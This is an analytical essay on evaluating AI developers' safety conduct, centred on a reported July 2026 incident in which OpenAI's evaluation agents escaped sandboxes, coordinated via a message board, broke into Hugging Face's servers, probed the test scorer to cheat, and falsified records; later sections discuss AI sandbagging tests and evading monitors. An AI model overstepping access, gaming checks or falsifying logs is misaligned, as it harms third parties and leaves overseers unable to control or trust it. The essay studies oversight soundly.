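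In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the public behaviour of 16 companies with a detailed guide based on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies scored worst on protecting models against theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero there means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. The low average probably reflects secrecy more than poor security. For most other commitments, such as publishing reports on models, a company that discloses nothing has failed to do what it promised.

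None of these three studies tests whether its scores predict accidents or safer models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute's scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. Testing whether scores predict safety would be difficult, because nine companies are a small sample and the careful ones may report more incidents. For now the scores are best used to compare disclosure and notice changes, such as xAI's fall from fourth to seventh place since the winter edition.

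The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic, the company with the best grades, has also sent some of the most confusing signals. In February it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, and dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In September its chief executive, Amodei, called for the industry to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On 19 November the company raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public, and on 30 November Amodei announced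 that it had delayed its next model.

The day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center made three charges, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as an advantage.
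- It weakened its safety policy in February.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, including Nobel laureates. But signing takes little effort, and a physicist's signature adds no inside information. Some signatories also have interests of their own. One co-founded the rival developer xAI, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised that company. The charges should be judged on the documents. The February change is in the published policy, and the Future of Life Institute, whose chair also signed the statement, had already asked Anthropic to reverse it.

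Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives Anthropic's own account of why it moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company decided that it first needed to improve alignment and the security around the model's parameters. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision. He still rejects stopping altogether, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because he thinks it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

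The delay was one of several measures:

| Measure | Cost to Anthropic | What an overseer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | A later model, unless the chips had other useful work | Earlier plans and records of chip use |
| Move more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to safety-related work | Slower capability research | What those people now do |
| Pause the general release of new frontier models | Lost sales | Whether a release happens |
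| Wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | Slower research with every generation | Internal usage logs |
| Admit evaluators who work inside the company | Exposure of secrets and failings | The evaluators' own account |

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) gives the figure for staff, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports the pause in releases.

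The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

The 14-day wait applies to every new frontier model, so it would have a larger effect if the company kept it up. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so it doesn't independently confirm Lifland's estimate. Häggström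 (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the wait as wholly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's AI from superintelligence, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

These estimates measure how much time the world gains, not what Anthropic gave up. Amodei writes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. The delay could therefore be a large sacrifice for the company and still do little for safety.

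The pause's value as a signal depends on facts that outsiders don't have. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asks whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be using the time and chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up little by pausing, and a careless company could have announced the same thing. Plans written before the decision would help settle this, especially if they show chips reserved for a November start.

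Anthropic also gains more than most companies from looking careful. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that other companies take more interest in the practice once candidates tell them so. This "race to the top", as he calls it, may well improve the industry, but it also makes R large, so the same sacrifice is weaker evidence. However, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its views on safety could bring "political backlash". Anthropic had also lost a Pentagon contract by refusing unrestricted use of its model. That refusal is better evidence than the delay because outsiders could see the loss, but it concerned weapons and surveillance, so it reveals little about how Anthropic would handle a model it couldn't control.

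Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. In February, Anthropic gave up a commitment to pause, and in November it chose a short delay at a time that suited it. These decisions are more compatible than they seem, because the commitment would have bound the company when pausing hurt most, for example if a rival were about to overtake it. An overseer can infer that Anthropic will give up some of its lead while it thinks the loss is tolerable, but not that it would stop if the loss were greater.

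### Whistleblowers and the law

Another reader of the same post thinks a fake pause is unlikely because somebody at Anthropic would expose it. If that's right, the risk of exposure by insiders deters a false announcement, which makes announcing a pause a more credible signal.

A serious problem is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it and feel safe reporting it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If only five know, it is about 10%. If protection raised each person's chance to 10%, those figures would become more than 99% and about 41%.

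California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting such concerns or use contracts to stop them from doing so. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report a monthly update.

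The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem in another team's work may fall outside it, as may contractors and former employees. Someone at Anthropic who had worried about a model filing false visa applications would have struggled to show a catastrophic risk. California's general labour law protects employees more broadly, but mainly when they report a breach of the law, and careless AI development is often legal. Neither law gives employees a general right to share confidential documents with journalists.

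New York's general labour law protects current and former employees and contractors who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. In the European Union, whistleblower protections have applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. They cover contractors, former staff and shareholders, and in some circumstances people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025.

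Staff may not use a whistleblowing policy even if it is good. The Future of Life Institute rates the quality of Meta's policy as reasonable, but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids the signer to criticise the company.

### What insiders have revealed

The best-known disclosure came in May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, and that people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former staff from the agreements.

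Kokotajlo's refusal was a costly signal of the kind overseers look for in companies. It made his concern about OpenAI more credible, because an employee with a grudge or a wish for attention would rarely give up so much. The case also shows why silence from other former staff meant little at the time.

Employees have since spoken in much larger numbers. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that AI progress might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Their statement is useful evidence about the industry because people who profit from rapid progress have little financial reason to ask for a way to slow it. It does not accuse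 any company or reveal any secrets.

Executives and insiders may disagree about what an insider meant. When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei brought up Jacob Coxon's recent resignation and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that Coxon rejected that description almost at once. So8res is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory of the MisAnthropic Statement, so he isn't neutral either. An overseer would do better to interview Coxon than to rely on either account.

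Confidentiality limits what even a willing insider can tell an overseer. If an insider says a model is dangerous but can't show the logs, the overseer has a reason to investigate but little proof. Most employees also know only their own part of the company's work.

Current staff who own shares have a financial reason to keep quiet that a ban on retaliation doesn't remove. An employee with $5 million of shares who discloses something that lowers the price by 2% loses $100,000, even if the employer doesn't retaliate. At a company worth more than a trillion dollars, thousands of people may be in a similar position. Praise from these insiders is also weak evidence, because it may increase the value of their shares.

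Companies choose what to release. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei wrote in September, "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). He gives this as a reason to let in outside evaluators. A leak is also selective, because the leaker chooses the documents. An overseer who receives one should ask the company for the rest of the file and ask other staff what is missing.

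### Well-meaning people can build dangerous systems

All this evidence is about people, and honest, cautious developers can still be wrong. Nobody has a reliable method for making very capable AI safe, so a careful team may follow the best available practice and still produce a model with a hidden objective. Mowshowitz makes this objection to Amodei, whose case for building AI depends on the belief that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that it will be enough later. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute gives the company with the best overall record a D+ for existential safety.

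The objection is correct, and it limits what conduct can establish. Suppose a careful developer's next model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and a careless developer's has a 40% chance. An overseer who can't tell which kind a company is, and thinks both equally likely, should put the risk at 30%. Proof that the company is careful lowers this to 20%. More evidence about the company's character can't lower it further, because the remaining risk comes from the state of the science.

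Conduct has a larger effect on whether a dangerous model, once built, is released. If the careful developer notices and holds back half of its dangerous models, it releases a dangerous one 10% of the time. If the careless developer holds back only a tenth, it releases one 36% of the time. The gap between them grows from a factor of two to 3.6. It shrinks again if the models are good at hiding the danger, because then neither developer gets a warning to act on.

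An overseer can therefore learn more from bad conduct than from good conduct. A regulator has grounds to inspect a company that breaks its promises and silences its staff, whatever its models are like. An excellent record justifies some trust in a company's logs and reports, but it is not a basis for certifying the company's next model as safe.

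## Comparing the sources: the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Overseers usually have more than one kind of evidence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they left traces in security alerts, incident files, staff observations and Hugging Face's own logs. This lets us compare when each source could have revealed the attack, and to whom.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require a model to exploit a software flaw, and turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to cut it off from the internet and from other agents. The agents got around both barriers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that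 communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. From 11 to 13 July, agents ran commands on dozens of the company's servers. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

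### Sixty-eight days from the first message to the alert

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days until the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | 68 |
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and some forbidden internet access | 54 |
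| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue | 22 |
| 4 July | The agents' activity brings down a shared software server | 15 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident | 14 |
| 11 July | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 8 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation | 0 |
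| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | – |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | – |

OpenAI did not identify its agents as the attackers until nine days after they first ran commands at Hugging Face, a week after the attack had ended. It then told the public within a day.

OpenAI had warnings but continued the evaluations. On 27 June, its on-call staff found that agents in the evaluation were using the shared server as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the outage, responders found an unauthorised account with lasting access to the server. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. By the time of the July response, at least two groups of staff had seen the message board, but the company writes that the leaders of the response did not know about it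 or understand its significance.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible but weak evidence, because the company expanded the system after studying this incident. The 27 June alert also came two weeks before the break-in and didn't prevent it. OpenAI now addresses that failure more directly by expecting staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

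Even the successful alert left time for further damage. It came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### How two companies' records matched

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. In its disclosure of 16 July, the company said the attacker was an AI agent but did not identify the model the agent used, as Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

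The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July responders searched files that the agents had stored with another company and found Hugging Face login credentials. They asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two during its own incident response, and that its investigators had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the same account, based on a talk by OpenAI staff at a security conference in August.

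The match is convincing because each company collected its records separately, for its own purposes. Finding the match depended on OpenAI asking. If OpenAI had quietly cleaned up its servers on 19 July, Hugging Face would still have had the server name in its logs and might have worked out the rest, but probably later.

### What an outside overseer could have seen

| Kind of evidence | What it contained | Could an overseer have seen it before 16 July? |
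|---|---|---|
| Test scores | How well the models hacked | Only if OpenAI shared them, and they would not have revealed the attack |
| Compute records and satellite images | At most, heavy use of chips | Partly, but they would not have distinguished this evaluation from other work |
| Monitoring | The alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and the agents' written reasoning | Not without access to OpenAI's systems |
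| Files an auditor would request | The advice to let the evaluation continue, and the record of the July outage | Only with access to the company |
| Staff | What a team noticed in late May | Only if one of them had come forward |
| Reports to others | A software flaw that OpenAI reported to the software's maker on 6 July | Not as a matter of routine |
| Victims' records | Files that agents wrote to Hugging Face from 26 May | Only by asking Hugging Face, which had no obvious reason to look |

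OpenAI was testing these models when they escaped, and the attack did not raise their scores. An overseer who received only the test results would have learned that the models were good at hacking, but not that they were hacking another company during the tests. The model that carried out most of the attack was a research prototype, so a scheme that tests models just before release would not have covered it.

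The earliest evidence outside OpenAI was at Hugging Face. On 26 May, 51 days before Hugging Face's disclosure, agents in an unrelated OpenAI training run used other people's exposed credentials to write files to Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was part of the July attack. The files were a sign that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet in ways the company had not intended, but they would have been easy to overlook because so many people upload files to the platform.

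A duty to report near misses would have given an overseer the best chance of a timely warning. If the October guidance from American federal agencies had already existed and been binding, it would have covered the late-May observation. With a 15-day deadline like California's, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the break-in. But somebody at OpenAI would first have had to recognise the observation as reportable, and the observation had not reached the people who handled the July outage.

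### Six days inside OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, the evaluation group, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. They planned to spend two days there at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in total.

The investigators started with about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and wrote), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI added a broader set from agents that had used the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. If the investigation had ended on schedule, its conclusions would have rested on less than a quarter of those transcripts. The investigators also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and spoke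 to nine researchers.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on a narrow remit of seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The remit excluded the agents' activity in May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. The published findings therefore explain in some detail how the agents cooperated, but they aren't enough to judge whether managers should have stopped them sooner.

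Wijk and colleagues are open about the other limits:

- They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.
- They could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.
- Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI agents did much of the reading, and the investigators consider those agents less reliable than human researchers.

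The investigators took no payment. They acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

According to The Decoder, METR says that a fuller investigation would need investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. By the end of their third visit, in mid-August, the METR and Redwood investigators had interviewed staff and received most of the relevant transcripts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's own report omits the exact instructions the company gave the agents.

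### Why California didn't require a report

California decided that the incident fell below the reporting threshold of SB 53, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and this attack caused none. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor was wrong to veto his broader bill in 2024. OpenAI also wants a stronger law and asked the state for one in August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

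OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. The European rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the activity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If the duty to report depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, which carried out a twentieth of the activity, the same attack by the internal model alone might have required no report in either place.

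California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. On 30 September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company under California's law against unfair business practices and its rules on public nuisance, which are much older than any AI law. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations.

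The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigators. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports and cooperated with the state.

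The state's most informative allegation, as reported by Xinhua, is that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, but told the public about only 27 cases. If both figures use the same definition, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of the escapes. The definitions may well differ, and some of the undisclosed incidents may be trivial or still under review. An overseer could find out by asking for both lists and the reason for each omission, and the attorney general, unlike METR and Redwood, can compel OpenAI to answer.

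### Where the accounts conflict

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but it leaves out the warnings since May and the help from Hugging Face's records. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI claims that it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline, in which the company found evidence of its agents' involvement and contacted Hugging Face. The conflict is smaller if Hugging Face's confirmation on 20 July counts as informing OpenAI.

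The accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face inferred from its own logs that the intrusion was an attempt to obtain the answers to a test, and OpenAI's first statement agreed. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Hugging Face's logs fit either motive, so outsiders with access to the agents' reasoning could learn something that they couldn't have learned from the logs.

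According to Greenblatt, more than 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. OpenAI wrote that none of the falsification attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. The two statements may concern different logs, and an overseer would need to establish which logs each one covers.

Agreement between accounts also needs checking, because one may repeat the other. Hugging Face says it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at the same point. Each company kept its own record, so the transcripts confirm Hugging Face's account. The state's complaint and the METR and Redwood report both put the number of attacking agents at about 700, but the complaint came out almost three months later and may repeat the published figure.

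### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

Two incomplete lists of incidents can help an overseer estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They tag some, release them and check what share of a second catch has tags.

Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, outsiders find 15, and 5 appear on both lists. Developers reported 5 of the outsiders' 15, or a third. If they report a third of all incidents, their 20 imply a total of about 60:

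20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

The two lists contain 30 different incidents between them, so roughly another 30 would be missing from both.

Wijk and colleagues ran a similar check on their own data. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent action that had produced each one. The share they found indicates how complete the transcripts are, and they concluded that the transcripts covered the vast majority of the relevant activity.

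The method works only if appearing on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to appear on the other. Conspicuous incidents break this rule because everyone tends to notice them. Suppose there were really 120 incidents:

| | Number | Developers report | Outsiders find | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 20 | 50%, or 10 | 40%, or 8 | 4 |
| Obscure | 100 | 10%, or 10 | 7%, or 7 | 0.7 |
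| Total | 120 | 20 | 15 | 4.7 |

The lists look almost the same as before, and the estimate is about 64, or little more than half the true number.

The estimate is also too low if some incidents are on one list only because of the other. Hugging Face's disclosure and records helped OpenAI recognise its own agents' attack, so finding that attack on both lists is weak evidence of how often OpenAI finds incidents unaided. If two of the five shared incidents reached the developers' list only because of outsiders, the independent figures are 18, 15 and 3, and the estimate rises to 90.

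Other mistakes push the estimate too high. Journalists may ignore incidents that a company has already disclosed, which shrinks the overlap. People may also fail to realise that two reports describe the same event. Until 20 July, an overseer who had both Hugging Face's public report of an attack by an unknown model and OpenAI's internal file on misbehaving agents could have counted one incident as two.

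The figures in the California lawsuit can't support such an estimate. If all 27 incidents OpenAI disclosed publicly are among the 80 it acknowledged to investigators, the formula gives 27 × 80 ÷ 27 = 80, the number on the longer list. This is because both lists come from the same company and neither includes incidents the company failed to notice.

### When sources fail together

Many of the documents about the July incident rely on the same records. OpenAI's technical report and the METR and Redwood investigation both draw on OpenAI's logs. CrowdStrike, the security firm that OpenAI says validated its key findings, was working on OpenAI's behalf. Hugging Face had the main evidence that OpenAI did not control.

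Less than three hours after the alert of 19 July, the agents also obtained credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised it. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials. If they had disabled the tool a day earlier, every account of the incident that relies on its alerts would have had the same gap.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an overseer has three sources, each of which misses half of all incidents. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all three miss the same incident only 12.5% of the time:

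0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

Now suppose that all three rely on one log, which is unavailable 30% of the time, and that each still misses half of all incidents overall. Without the log, they all miss the incident. With it, each misses about 28.6%, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.286 ≈ 0.5. The chance that all three miss an incident is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.286³ ≈ 0.32

The overseer misses 32% of incidents instead of 12.5%, even though each source looks as good as before. Adding a fourth source of the same quality that reads the same log would only reduce this to about 30.5%. Adding an outsider who has separate records and finds just one incident in five would reduce it to about 25%.

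## Which signals keep working for superhuman systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents revealed their activity by leaving messages for each other, bringing down a shared server and storing stolen credentials where investigators later found them. A superhuman system, meaning an AI more capable than the best human experts at most of the work needed to oversee it, might leave no such traces. Nobody has had to oversee one yet, so judgments about which outside signals would still work rest more on argument than on past cases.

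### Four conditions

An overseer could rely on an outside signal about a superhuman system if the signal met four conditions:

1. The AI cannot alter the record.
2. The signal does not depend on the AI making visible mistakes.
3. It arrives before the harm is irreversible.
4. People can still interpret it and act on it.

Car regulators can take most of this for granted. A car doesn't edit its own crash data, its faults cause accidents that people notice, and the maker can recall the model after the first few.

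The conditions are meant for the worst case, in which the AI works against the people overseeing it. A signal that fails a condition may still be useful if the AI isn't hiding anything or is bad at hiding things.

| Signal | The AI can't alter it | Needs no visible mistake | Arrives in time | People can interpret it and act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute records | Partly: an AI that helps run a data centre might edit its logs, but not a supplier's invoices | Yes: training uses chips however the model behaves | Yes for a large run; no for a model that already exists | Partly: the total is clear, but its link to danger weakens |
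| Chips, power and buildings | Mostly: the satellites and meters belong to others | Yes, for the same reason | As for compute records | Partly: they show capacity, not purpose |
| Process audits | Less and less: AI writes more of the code and documents | Yes: an auditor can find a missing safeguard before anything fails | Only if the audit comes before the decision | Only while staff understand their own work |
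| Incident reports | Partly: victims keep separate records | No | Often too late for the worst harms | Usually, once someone has found the cause |
| Monitoring in use | Weakly: the AI writes its own reasoning and may reach the logs | No: something has to look wrong | Only if an alert or a block comes fast enough | Less and less: there is too much to read, and it gets harder to follow |
| Developers' conduct | Mostly: people make the decisions, though AI may inform them | Yes | Often: promises and staffing are visible before a release | Yes, but it reveals little about the model |
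| Insiders | Mostly: people can testify without the AI's help | Partly: somebody has to notice a problem | Sometimes | Yes, if they understood what they saw |

No signal in the table meets all four conditions without reservation. Physical evidence comes closest. Monitoring does badly, even though it gives overseers some of their most detailed evidence today.

### Evidence of large training runs

Even a highly deceptive model can't reduce the computing power used to train it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, use computing power to trigger an international "pause button" on training. They argue that tests for dangerous capabilities miss the kinds of failure nobody has thought of, while people can measure computing power before a dangerous capability exists. Anthropic has called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs"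 to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

Physical evidence shows the size of a training run more reliably than it shows how capable the resulting model is. Each year, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability, by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60, so any compute threshold has to keep falling. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise the threshold using a broad set of capability tests, and lower it when a model reaches a given score with less computing power than earlier models needed.

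That brings tests back into a method designed to avoid them. A model that deliberately did badly on the tests would make progress look slower than it was and keep the threshold too high. The experts could reduce this risk by testing many models from different developers. Al Ramiah and colleagues also recommend a substantial safety margin while tests remain imprecise.

Physical evidence also helps much less once a dangerous model exists. Barnett notes that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The 10,000 chips in the invented company's data centre, with their cooling and other equipment, draw about 17 MW. Eight of them would draw about 14 kW, roughly as much as five household ovens. Satellites would not detect that, and most of the sensors and inspections that researchers have proposed for verifying treaties are meant for projects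 that use thousands of chips for months.

### When AI does the research

Process audits and evidence about conduct both concern people. They become less useful as people do less of the work.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before that output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. It quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

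Suppose an auditor finds that two managers signed a release, as the company's rules require. If neither understood what the AI had built, their signatures prove only that they signed. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose auditing what people understand:

1. The auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and studies the code, results and decision records before telling the staff responsible.
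2. The staff then answer questions at a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They can use AI to find and display their work, but not to produce answers.
3. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them has to give an adequate explanation.
4. If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they have corrected the problem. Repeated failures lead to wider suspensions.

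The auditor can check a random sample of the work. If staff would fail on a quarter of it, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). If they would fail on 5% of it, the auditor needs 90 audits for the same chance.

Nobody has yet tried such an audit at a frontier developer. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take three months, about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They also accept that if the pilot found no gaps, this could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audit doesn't detect ignorance.

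An AI would struggle to alter the answers staff give when auditors ask them to explain a system in a room without AI. It could still mislead staff beforehand, because those who learned how the system works by asking the AI might sincerely repeat a false explanation. The audits also wouldn't reveal a hidden objective, since they don't require staff to explain why a model behaves as it does, which nobody in the industry can do well. With a superhuman system, staff might fail most of the time. The audit would then be working as intended, but the company would have a strong reason to abandon it.

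Developer conduct loses value as a signal more slowly, since people still decide whether to release a model or admit an inspector. But even careful managers can act only on the warnings they receive, and AI may write the reports they read. Automation could also leave far fewer researchers at each company, and so fewer potential whistleblowers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that this could concentrate decisions about dangerous capabilities in a handful of people.

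### What a clean record is worth

Incident reports and monitoring both depend on failures being visible. People are naturally reassured when a system runs for months without a reported failure, and statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much reassurance this gives.

Suppose incidents happen at random, at a rate of p per session. The chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, find the rate at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

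(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. After 30,000 comparable sessions without an incident, the limit is 3 ÷ 30,000, or about 1 in 10,000.

That may not be low enough. A developer with 10 million customer sessions a day could have up to 1,000 incidents every day without exceeding the limit.

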